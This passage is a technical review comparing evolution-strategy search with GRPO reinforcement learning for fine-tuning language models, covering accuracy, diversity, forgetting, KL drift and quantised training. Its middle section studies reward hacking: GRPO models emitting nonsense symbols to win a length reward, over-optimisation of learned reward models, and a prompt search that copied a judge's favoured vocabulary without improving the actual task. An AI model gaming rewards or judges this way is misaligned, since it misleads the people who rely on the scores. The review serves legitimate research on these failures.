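Sarkar and colleagues instead matched hardware and time when they trained the recurrent model RWKV-7 with EGGROLL and with GRPO, three runs each. On Countdown, with 1.5 billion parameters and one GPU, EGGROLL reached 35% on the validation problems and GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL also outperformed GRPO on GSM8K, with 7 billion parameters and eight GPUs.

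EGGROLL got through far more answers than GRPO in the same time. On Countdown, EGGROLL made 618 updates and GRPO made 915. If each update used one full batch of parallel answers (1,024 for EGGROLL and 64 for GRPO), EGGROLL trained on about 633,000 answers and GRPO on about 59,000. On GSM8K, EGGROLL made 260 updates with batches of 8,192 and GRPO made 340 with batches of 256, which gives a ratio of about 24 to one on the same assumption. Comparing the methods over equal time is right for someone with a fixed number of GPUs and a program to score the answers, because the extra answers take no additional GPU time or human work, but it would be wrong if people had to read them.

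The choice of RWKV also matters, because a recurrent model leaves more room for a large population. With an ordinary transformer, Qwen3-4B-Base, EGGROLL only matched RL. After EGGROLL training on DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 mathematics problems, the model averaged 41.4% on five benchmarks, up from 28.0%. RL also averaged 41.4%, but EGGROLL scored 8.4 points higher on MATH500 and RL scored 8.8 points higher on Minerva. Sarkar and colleagues took the RL results from earlier work by another group and matched the shared settings, such as maximum answer length.

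EGGROLL also raised the scores of a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 and from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025 after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. The researchers reported no RL result for comparison because they judged GRPO infeasible at that size, given the extra memory that Adam needs.

### One try or many

The scores so far have been Pass@1, a model's accuracy on a single try. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct, and a model with a lower Pass@1 can have a higher Pass@K. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so its Pass@1 and Pass@32 are both 60%. If another model always solves half the problems and has a 10% chance per try on the others, its Pass@1 is 55%, but its Pass@32 is 98%.

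Ba and colleagues, who belong to neither Qiu's group nor Sarkar's, compared ES with GRPO on both measures at equal estimated computation. ES used 32 perturbed models, each giving one answer per prompt, while GRPO used eight answers per prompt, because each GRPO answer takes four times as much computation by the count above. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on it and five other tasks, including programming and science questions. They trained a fourth, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on DeepScaleR and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Each table cell gives average Pass@1, then average Pass@32. In the last two columns, each method had half of the updates.

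| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES | ES, then GRPO | GRPO, then ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 | 42.3 / 80.0 | 42.1 / 79.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 | 46.7 / 76.5 | 46.6 / 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 | 60.8 / 82.0 | 60.4 / 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 | 52.3 / 79.2 | 51.6 / 78.2 |

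GRPO had the better Pass@1 on all four models, and ES had the better Pass@32. The Pass@1 result is the reverse of the Countdown result. On GSM8K itself, GRPO raised the small Qwen model from 70.3% to 78.1%, while ES raised it only to 73.2%. On Qwen2.5-7B, ES slightly lowered average Pass@1.

Short training may have held ES back. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so two passes in batches of 64 are roughly 230 updates, under half as many as in the Countdown runs. But longer training does not seem to put ES ahead on a single try. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) ran both methods on GSM8K for 500 updates with batches of 512, on six Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. ES typically matched GRPO at two tries and led only with more. Hayes and several of the others are from the laboratory that produced the Countdown results, so they had no obvious reason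 to favour GRPO. ES's large single-try lead on Countdown therefore seems to come from that task, or from the RL baselines used there, rather than from a general advantage of search.

The differences in Pass@32 were modest: ES scored 0.9 to 3.4 points above GRPO, and on Qwen2.5-7B it scored only 0.1 points above the untrained model. In the GSM8K runs, GRPO ended below the untrained model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task.

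How much this matters for preferences depends on how people will use the model. Someone chatting with an assistant usually sees one response, so a gain in Pass@1 is closer to the goal of preference training. Coverage, meaning how many problems the model can solve given enough tries, matters more if a checker or a reward model picks the best of several drafts. A majority vote among the answers can also turn some coverage into accuracy without a checker. With 32 votes, ES scored 0.2 to 1.0 points higher than GRPO on three of Ba and colleagues' four models and 0.6 points lower on the other.

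### Entropy

The usual explanation for GRPO's loss of coverage is that it makes the model too sure of itself. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A 50–50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 choice has an entropy of 0.06. For a simple policy, one policy-gradient step of size η changes entropy by approximately

−η · Cov(log p, pA),

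where p is a token's probability and A its advantage. If the tokens that the model already favours also tend to earn positive advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Repeated over many updates, this can squeeze out unusual routes to a right answer.

Ba and colleagues measured entropy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while they trained the small Qwen model on GSM8K. Entropy dropped substantially under GRPO and changed little under ES.

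They also offer a theoretical reason why a population should help. If N perturbed models have success rates p₁ to p_N, with an average of p̄, one answer from each is at least as likely to include a correct one as N answers from a single model with success rate p̄:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) ≥ 1 − (1 − p̄)^N.

With two models at 90% and 10%, the left side is 91% and the right side is 75%. This inequality holds for the population, but training discards the population and keeps one updated model. The theorem extends the benefit to the updated model only if its success rates are extremely close to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the population. For 32 tries, if the two differ by about 0.7 percentage points, the mixture must beat the original model's Pass@32 by about 23 points for the guarantee to apply. All the gains in the table are far smaller than that, so the evidence for ES's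 coverage is experimental.

Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that in the GSM8K runs ES trained with greedy decoding while GRPO trained on sampled answers. Under greedy decoding, a token only has to be the model's top choice, so raising its probability from 60% to 99% doesn't increase the reward. Under sampling it does, because the token is chosen more often. Decoding can't explain all of the difference, since ES still had the higher Pass@32 when it trained the DeepSeek model with sampling. But search doesn't inherently prevent a model's answers from becoming less varied. When Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train Qwen3-1.7B for single-try success, the model's answers converged towards a single one.

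The RL baselines also had few safeguards. Ba and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of only 0.001 in their GRPO runs on GSM8K, and Hayes and colleagues set theirs to zero. Neither study used known remedies such as looser clipping of updates or rewards for varied answers. Hayes and colleagues object that such remedies need careful tuning and can work against the main reward. That may be true, but a comparison with RL designed to keep answers varied would be fairer.

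### GRPO and ES in sequence

GRPO does better when the model gets one try and ES when it gets many, so Ba and colleagues ran one after the other. On the Llama model, running ES after GRPO raised Pass@32 from 77.0 with GRPO alone to 78.5 and lowered Pass@1 by only half a point. Running GRPO last gave a Pass@32 of 76.5, lower than with GRPO alone.

On the DeepSeek model, the opposite order, ES followed by GRPO, worked better. It had the highest Pass@32 of all five versions and was within 0.6 points of GRPO's Pass@1. On the two Qwen models, neither order matched ES on Pass@32 or GRPO on Pass@1. The GRPO run for the DeepSeek model was a checkpoint released with another paper, so the runs on that model are less closely matched than the rest. Combining the methods gives developers some intermediate options, but these results don't show a reliable way to combine them.

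### Population size, model size and mirrored pairs

Theory gives some reason to think larger models do not need larger populations. Ba and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with four population sizes. The table shows the smoothed training reward after 300 updates.

| Model | 8 perturbed models | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
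| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

The smallest model needed 32 perturbed models to come within 0.01 of the result with 64, and the other two needed 16. With eight, the smallest model got worse as training went on. Ba and colleagues conclude that the number of perturbed models needed for stable training appears to shrink as models grow.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks from the table, because the larger models also had less left to learn. Between updates 100 and 300, with 64 perturbed models, the reward of the 3-billion-parameter model rose by only 0.007. The shortfall from using 16 instead was 0.003, or about 40% of that rise. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shortfall was about 26% of the rise. The step from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters therefore supports the claim, but the step to 3 billion adds little evidence. A harder task, on which all the models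 had room to improve, would test the claim better.

Another test examined whether to pair each perturbation with its mirror image, as MeZO and EGGROLL do. Subtracting one score from the other cancels noise only if the two scores are positively correlated. On SST-2, with a fixed batch of text and a smooth loss, the correlation was 0.92, and the difference had only 16% of the variance of a single score. When the small Qwen model wrote new answers to GSM8K problems, the correlation was 0.13 even with the same random seed, and the difference had twice the variance of a single score. Once the two perturbed models pick different tokens, the rest of their answers diverge. Mirrored pairs had no advantage in a full training run with equal compute, which is consistent with Kaya and Hashemi's success in dropping them from EGGROLL. Preference training also scores newly written responses, so pairing would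 probably help little there.

### Models above 14 billion parameters

There is little evidence at larger sizes. Hayes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on MATH, using a population of 32 and otherwise much the same settings as for small models. They compared these with public RL checkpoints from SimpleRL-Zoo, so the amount of computation was again not matched. At 14 billion parameters, ES had the higher Pass@K on all three benchmarks they used. At 32 billion, it was clearly ahead only on Minerva, where its lead grew with the number of tries, and was about level with RL on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The untrained model never overtook the ES model at either size.

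The most detailed figures are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Across the three benchmarks, the ES model solved 84 problems that the untrained model had got wrong and failed 24 that the untrained model had got right. Oat-Zero, the RL model, solved 52 and failed 106. On more than a quarter of those 106, Oat-Zero's answer entropy was close to zero, meaning it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. The ES model's wrong answers were more varied, which leaves more chance of finding a correct answer through further sampling.

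The 32-billion-parameter run shows that a population of about 30 can still train a model more than four times the size of the largest Qwen model in the Countdown experiments. It is less certain that search matches RL at that size, because the evidence comes from one model trained on one dataset by a laboratory that developed the method.

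## Reward hacking, drift and forgetting

A Countdown equation either hits its target or misses it, so a model can hardly raise its score without solving the problem. Most rewards are easier to cheat. Standard RLHF limits reward hacking with a KL penalty, which the basic form of ES lacks. Much current RL also omits the penalty. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) ran GRPO without it in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* and call this common practice.

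An unconstrained search might exploit flaws in the reward or damage abilities that the reward does not measure. There is a little evidence that ES exploits flawed rewards less than RL does, and rather more evidence that it damages other abilities.

### Training a model to be brief

Qiu and colleagues base their claim that ES resists reward hacking on one experiment, in which they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward was

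R = −|length of the response − length of the shortest correct answer|,

counted in characters. Training used two questions. One was the sum 3 + 5. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, and the listed answer was "No". (Given the premise, "Yes" would be more logical, but only the length of the listed answer counts.) Because the reward ignores content, a model that answers the sum with "#" gets full marks.

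They ran each setting four times, training for 1,000 updates, then sampled 20 responses to each of eight new questions, such as what the capital of France is. The table rescales the reward so that 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off. It covers the settings with an average reward above 0.85.

| Method | Reward | KL from the original model | Hacking in some runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
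| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

Models trained with GRPO sometimes answered with nonsense symbols instead of words when the penalty was small or absent, but models trained with ES never did. At the narrower noise width, ES got slightly less reward than the best GRPO setting but kept the model much closer to the original. At the wider width, ES got more reward than that GRPO setting and still kept the model closer to the original. Its rewards also varied far less from run to run.

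The averages leave out every run that hacked, so they make GRPO look better than it was in the two settings where hacking occurred. GRPO's KL figures are also very noisy. KL was higher with a small penalty than with none, although a penalty should lower it. With four runs or fewer per setting, this is probably chance. ES had 12 runs, four at each of three noise widths. If ES runs hacked one time in five, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no hacking in 12 runs.

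Neither method had pushed this reward to its limit. A score of 0.889 means that responses missed the ideal length by 222 characters on average. Further training might have produced hacks that did not appear in these runs. An earlier version of the paper may have reported some. The LessWrong post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, which discusses the September 2025 version, mentions "a couple of examples" under ES, but the February 2026 version reports none.

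### Are hacks fragile?

ES maximises the average reward of randomly perturbed copies of the current model. Qiu and colleagues argue that this protects against reward hacking, because perturbing a hacked model usually lowers its reward. Suppose that an honest model earns 0.90 and its perturbed copies average 0.88, while a hacked model earns 1.00 and its copies average 0.70. ES then favours the honest model, whereas a method that scores only the unperturbed model favours the hacked one. But if the hacked model's copies average 0.95, ES favours it too. ES avoids solutions whose reward drops sharply under perturbation, so the argument holds only if hacks are fragile in this way.

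Some evidence supports the part about fragility. Qiu and colleagues cite 2018 work by Lehman and colleagues, who trained a network of nearly 167,000 parameters and found that ES produced solutions more robust to random changes in the weights than a finite-difference method did. But a habit such as flattering the user or padding every answer could also be robust to such changes. Commenters on the LessWrong post raised this objection. One saw no reason for reward hacks to be more brittle than other strategies and suggested measuring the reward around hacked solutions. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement.

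ES favours good neighbourhoods over bad ones, but it evidently does not need a flat one. Late in Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku run, models perturbed at the usual noise width scored several standard deviations below the current model, so ES had reached a model much better than its neighbours.

Qiu and colleagues offer another explanation that fits this experiment more closely. RL samples each token at random, so it can produce a nonsense symbol by chance. If each GRPO update used both questions, with 30 responses to each, the run sampled 60,000 responses. A symbol with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a response would appear about 60 times even if training never made it more likely, and it would earn a high reward each time. ES used greedy decoding, so a perturbed model writes the symbol only if the noise makes it the most likely token. If this explanation is right, ES might lose some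 of its protection when it trains on sampled responses.

They suggest more generally that noise in the parameters smooths out a jagged reward, a hypothesis they say still needs direct evidence. Yet in their statement on wider impact, they write that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. An experiment on the length of answers to eight easy questions cannot support that claim.

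### Search on a learned reward model

Unlike the length rule, which has an obvious flaw that anyone can look for, a learned reward model has flaws that nobody knows about in advance. Search exploits them, as RL does, because both favour whatever scores well. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an optimiser can exploit a scorer's weakness without understanding it, just by keeping the outputs with high scores.

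A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) with different numbers, shows how this happens. A model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a worthless one 2% of the time. The answers' true values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The reward model ranks the first two correctly, at 0.6 and 0.4, but mistakenly gives the worthless answer 1.0. The table uses the exact solution behind DPO to find the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β.

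| KL penalty β | Chance of the worthless answer | Average score from the reward model | Average true value | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 0.86 | 0.29 | 2.07 |

The score keeps rising, while the true value rises a little and then collapses, which researchers call over-optimisation. Any optimiser that solved the problem exactly, with or without gradients, would produce the same table, because the best policy depends only on the reward and the penalty. Search could do better only if it failed to reach that policy or if its noise happened to rule out the hack. A small KL divergence does not guarantee that the policy is no worse than the original. In the example, the policy is already worse at a divergence of 0.34, which is not far above the figure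 for ES in the conciseness experiment.

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in 2023 by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they found that the gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as persisting across RLHF, DPO and selection among sampled responses. The last method uses no gradients. It samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and drawing more responses makes it more likely to find one whose score is too high.

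Wahi describes a gradient-free search that went wrong in a production system, where it altered a language model's instructions and a judge model scored the results. One change raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The model's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the usual test for over-optimisation, which compares the average proxy reward with the average gold reward on held-out prompts. Nobody seems to have published such a test for ES or other parameter search on language models. A useful one would train the same policy on the same reward model with ES and with GRPO, then compare gold rewards both at equal KL and at equal proxy reward. Comparing only at equal KL could mislead, because ES and GRPO may change the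 model's outputs in different ways to earn the same score.

No one appears to have tested whether ES-trained models seek reward in other settings. The LessWrong post suggested running ES in an environment that OpenAI used to study reward hacking, which would be a harder test than asking for short answers.

### Abilities lost while learning Countdown

There is more evidence on forgetting, and it started a dispute. In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained two small models with ES and GRPO on 200 examples from each of four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by no more than about four points. The gap was much larger for Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, where GRPO scored 37.6% and ES 15.2%. These results already conflicted with the Countdown results of Qiu and colleagues. Abdi and colleagues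 suggested that differences in the GRPO code, the settings or the evaluation might explain the conflict.

They were mainly concerned with how training on one task affected a model's other abilities. While training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, they tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Its HellaSwag accuracy stayed about level under GRPO but kept falling under ES, eventually to about 10% below its best value. ES made nearly all its gains on Countdown in the first 200 or so updates, so the later HellaSwag losses came with almost no further improvement on Countdown.

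Abdi and colleagues blamed the forgetting on the size and spread of ES's weight changes. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. ES had changed nearly all of the weights, while GRPO had left about 95% of them almost unchanged. But they tested for forgetting only on HellaSwag, and an association between large weight changes and forgetting does not show that one causes the other.

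### A random walk with a little learning in it

Three months later, Hoy and colleagues described the weight changes in more detail. They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn (Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension), with 100 ES updates per task. The two methods reached similar accuracy on most tasks but changed the weights in very different ways.

| Total weight change | ES | GRPO |
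|---|---|---|
| Length after one task | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Length after four tasks | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| Share of weights that moved by 0.00001 or less, after four tasks | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| Stable rank after four tasks | 1,078 | 103 |

Stable rank measures roughly how many independent directions a weight matrix changed in. GRPO made a small change in relatively few directions, while ES made a large change in many directions.

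Almost all of the ES change is a random walk. Suppose that the reward did not depend on the weights at all. Each update would still add a random vector to them, and after T updates the expected squared distance from the start would be

α²Td / N,

where α is the step size, d the number of parameters and N the population size. With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about four billion parameters, the formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. Those are the distances in the table, to the nearest whole number, although the formula has no term for the task.

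As in the runs by Dailey and colleagues, the model still learns because most of the random movement has little effect on the task. The total weight change from ES is also nearly at right angles to the change from GRPO. Yet when Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of the two trained models in various proportions, accuracy did not collapse for any blend. This suggests that the two models, though far apart, lie in the same broad region of good accuracy.

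That plateau is specific to the training tasks, and other abilities can change as the model moves across it. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Forgetting was clearer in a single run with Llama-3.2-3B. Its Countdown accuracy was about 37% right after training on that task with either method. After the three later tasks, it had fallen to 20.3% under ES and risen to 40.3% under GRPO.

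Hoy and colleagues recommend stopping early. With 300 ES updates per task instead of 100, Qwen3-4B lost much more of what it had learned earlier. But stopping early also meant lower accuracy on chemistry alone, 68.1% after 100 updates compared with 76.5% after 300.

### The reply from the ES laboratory

In May 2026, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues answered the criticism in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. Their lab, Cognizant AI Lab, also produced the original ES results. They trained models on Countdown, GSM8K or ProofWriter (a set of logic problems) and tracked several of the models' earlier abilities throughout training.

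They argue that what looks like forgetting is often temporary drift. In the Countdown run they plot, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 updates but returned to its original level by the end. They also found that RL can cause forgetting, as GSM8K accuracy dropped sharply when they trained a model on ProofWriter with GRPO. Across all their settings, however, the median change on earlier tasks was −2.5 points for ES with a population of 30, compared with +0.3 for GRPO.

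The evidence for recovery is weaker than that one run suggests. Over three Countdown runs, HellaSwag accuracy finished an average of 8.2 points below its starting level, with a standard deviation of 9.0, so some runs evidently did not recover. A random walk may restore an ability by chance, but the reward does not favor restoring it.

Their evidence that forgetting can be reduced is much better. The random-walk formula has N in the denominator, so larger populations should drift less. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this, along with a cheaper remedy called anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their original values θ₀ after every update:

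θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀).

The number λ sets the strength of the pull. With α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, each update removes 0.5% of the accumulated change. A pure random walk under that pull would stop spreading at about the distance it would cover in 100 updates without it. A second version shrinks each weight's change by a fixed amount instead of a percentage, which returns many weights exactly to their original values. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after training Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown.

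| Method | Countdown | HellaSwag | Average of six earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES, population 30 | +45.3 | −8.2 | −5.2 |
| ES, population 128 | +48.6 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| ES, population 256 | +48.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| ES, population 30, percentage pull | +43.8 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| ES, population 30, fixed pull | +44.3 | −2.1 | −0.9 |

A population of 128 takes more than four times as many evaluations as one of 30. The pull adds only 1% to 2% to the running time and lowers the Countdown score by one or two points, but its strength, λ, has to be chosen. The model still forgets if λ is too small and stops learning the new task if it is too large.

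These results also suggest that the size of the weight change doesn't determine how much a model forgets. Even with the largest population, ES moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO but caused very little forgetting. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that forgetting comes from random drift in directions that the new task doesn't constrain.

Ba and colleagues found that a small share of the larger weight changes accounts for the gains from ES. In August 2026 they suggested that the earlier studies had mostly seen overfitting to small training sets. The separate studies by Abdi, Hoy and Schweighofer and their colleagues did all use only 200 training examples per task. But larger populations and anchored decay reduced forgetting with the same 200 examples, so drift must cause at least part of it.

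The important question for preference training is whether drift erodes behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests. These experiments all trained on tasks with checkable answers, and none measured safety. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) names alignment and safety as the next thing to study.

### How a large weight change can leave a small KL

ES moves the weights much further than GRPO, yet in the conciseness experiment it changed the model's answers less. Both can be true because weights differ enormously in how much they affect the output. For a small change δ in the weights, Ba and colleagues give the approximation

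KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Take a model with two weights and sensitivities of 10 and 0.000001. Moving the first by 0.3 gives a KL of 0.45. Moving the first by 0.1 and the second by 100 gives only 0.055, although the weights have moved more than 300 times as far.

F also depends on the prompt. A direction that hardly affects answers about arithmetic may greatly affect answers about chemistry, so the same model can have a small KL on one task and a large one on another. Hoy and colleagues found that after training on Countdown, the KL on Countdown prompts was 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. Later training on mathematics shifted the answers to chemistry questions by an average of 0.62 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. One ES run raised the ES average a lot, but the median was still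 0.31. Schweighofer and colleagues found the same pattern with a population of 30, where ES had a lower KL than GRPO on Countdown and a higher one on earlier tasks. Larger populations or anchored decay mostly closed the gap on the earlier tasks.

In the conciseness experiment, Qiu and colleagues obtained the figure of 0.274 from eight short factual questions, much like the ones used in training. It shows that ES kept the model's behaviour close to the original on questions of that kind, but it does not measure how far the model had drifted on essays, code or requests for dangerous advice.

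### Adding a KL term to the search score

Anchored decay restrains the weights. A search can also restrain the outputs, as RLHF does, by subtracting a penalty from each perturbed model's reward before it computes the z-scores:

score of model n = Rₙ − β · KLₙ.

If one perturbed model has a reward of 0.90 and a KL of 1.5, and another has a reward of 0.88 and a KL of 0.3, their penalized scores with β = 0.05 are 0.825 and 0.865, so the search moves towards the second. The penalty can be computed from the probabilities that the perturbed and original models give to sampled responses, without a gradient. Zhang and Ying's vote-based search uses a similar penalty, while ComPO's online version shortens its steps when the model drifts too far.

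The noise itself pushes every perturbed model away from the original, by an amount that depends on σ and is probably similar across the population. Subtracting the average score cancels this shared effect. The remaining differences show which directions move the model toward or away from the original.

Measuring the KL from the original model requires running that model on every response, which roughly doubles the computation for scoring. Keeping a second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model in memory also takes another 14 gigabytes, which reduces the main advantage of search, its low memory use. If the search uses greedy decoding, the log-ratio on each response does not estimate the KL, because the response is not a random sample from the policy. The search would have to sample its responses, which makes the scores noisier, or compare the two models' full next-token probabilities at each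 position.

A KL term also restrains the model only on the prompts used to compute it. With a small population, ES tends to change the answers to unrelated prompts more than GRPO does, and a penalty measured only on the training questions could miss much of that change. Adding unrelated prompts to the KL estimate would address this but would require more evaluations per update. Anchored decay needs no prompts, but it shrinks useful changes as well as harmful ones.

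## Objectives that policy gradients cannot reach or reach badly

The case for search would be stronger if policy gradients could not train some models or pursue some goals at all. A reward without a derivative is not enough to justify search. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) argues that training without gradients widens the range of both objectives and hardware. The candidates for what policy gradients cannot handle are weights stored as small integers, scores that depend on several answers at once, rewards read from inside the model, and systems that include ordinary programs.

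### Small steps lost in rounding

Developers often shrink a finished model by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight needs a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, but it is hard to train because it can take only 16 values. Suppose neighbouring values of a weight lie 0.01 apart. In the main runs of Qiu and colleagues, one ES update changed a weight by roughly 0.00009, less than a hundredth of that gap. Five hundred such updates in the same direction should move the weight by four and a half gaps, but if the computer rounds to the nearest permitted value after each update, the weight never moves.

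Random rounding is one remedy. It rounds an update of 0.009 gaps up to a full gap 0.9% of the time and down to zero otherwise, so the update is correct on average. But after 500 updates the typical error is about two gaps, nearly half the intended movement. *QuZO* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used random rounding in a search on 4- and 8-bit models and got results comparable to MeZO's on supervised tasks.

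Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026), in *Quantized Evolution Strategies*, instead keep what rounding removes and add it to the next update. This is an old technique from signal processing. With ĝ as the search's estimate of the gradient and e as the leftover from earlier updates, their method, QES, computes

u = αĝ + γe, change in weight = round(u), new e = u − round(u).

If γ = 1 and every update is 0.2 gaps, the total goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. The weight then moves up one gap, leaving a total of −0.4. After that, it moves one gap every five updates, which matches the intended 0.2 gaps per update. QES also rounds its noise at random, so every perturbed model is a valid quantised model.

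Xu and colleagues show that the stored weights stay within half a gap of the values that high-precision training would produce with the same updates. Their argument requires γ = 1, but in practice they use values such as 0.9. At 0.9, a steady update can build up to at most ten times its size, so it never moves the weight if it is smaller than 0.05 gaps. When they lowered γ to 0.58, accuracy in one test fell from 16.0% to 4.6%.

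QES lets the leftover fade to save memory. Storing it at 16 bits per weight would take four times as much space as the 4-bit weights, so QES saves only the random seeds and rewards of the last 50 or so updates and recalculates the leftover from them each time. With γ = 0.9, an error from 50 updates ago has shrunk to 0.5% of its original size, so dropping older updates loses little, but the recalculation takes extra computing.

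The test was Countdown, with 300 updates, and the figures are percentages of problems solved. The W8A8 format uses 8-bit numbers for both weights and activations.

| Model and format | Before training | QuZO | QES, leftover stored | QES, leftover recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit | 3.5 | 5.3 | 18.1 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8-bit | 4.2 | 4.5 | 22.1 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, W8A8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 |
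| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | 2.8 | 14.3 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit | 4.5 | 15.9 | 33.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, W8A8 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 31.7 | 21.4 |

QES clearly beats QuZO. Recalculating the leftover usually lowers the score only slightly, though in the last row it lowers it by ten points. Both versions of QES score well below the 37.3% and 60.5% that ordinary ES reached on models of these sizes at normal precision, although those runs had 500 updates.

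### Training quantised models with gradients

If only a model's weights are quantised, backpropagation can still compute the slope at each weight's permitted value, because the network's output varies smoothly with the weights. Taking a small step from there is difficult, but QuZO's results show that a search has the same difficulty. Xu and colleagues' claim that methods based on backpropagation "cannot be used on quantized models" is therefore too strong, and they ran no gradient-based baseline.

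Several gradient methods work with quantised weights. QLoRA freezes the quantised weights and trains a small high-precision adapter by backpropagating through them. Quantisation-aware training usually keeps a high-precision master copy of the weights, rounds it for the forward pass, and treats the rounding as having a slope of one in the backward pass. *ECO* (2026) removes the master copy by storing the rounding error in the optimiser's momentum, which is the same basic idea as QES but with a backpropagated gradient. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) uses the gradient to propose changes to 4-bit weights, then chooses among them by the loss each one produces.

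Xu and colleagues object that the backward pass has to convert the weights back to higher precision, which takes memory, and that treating rounding as if it had a slope is unstable in deep networks. Both objections are reasonable, and they make this mainly an argument about memory. Zhou and colleagues report that QuZO needed 2.94 times less memory than quantised gradient training on a 7-billion-parameter model. *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* describes another search method, which leaves the integers unchanged and perturbs the scale, an ordinary decimal number, that converts them into weights. It used over 18 times less memory than training all the weights at 16 bits, but much of that saving comes from quantisation itself.

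This problem can arise when training on human preferences, though the preference objective doesn't cause it. For example, someone might want to adapt a 4-bit assistant on a laptop to their own taste. Search would suit that hardware, but DPO on an adapter is the obvious alternative, and a fair test would compare the two at equal memory.

### A language model made only of integers

Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch in 8-bit integers. The model is a recurrent network with no activation functions. Its only nonlinearity is clipping, in which a sum such as 100 + 100 becomes 127, the largest value a signed 8-bit integer can hold. Because the weights and intermediate results are all integers, the slope of the network's output is zero or undefined everywhere, so plain backpropagation gets no usable gradient.

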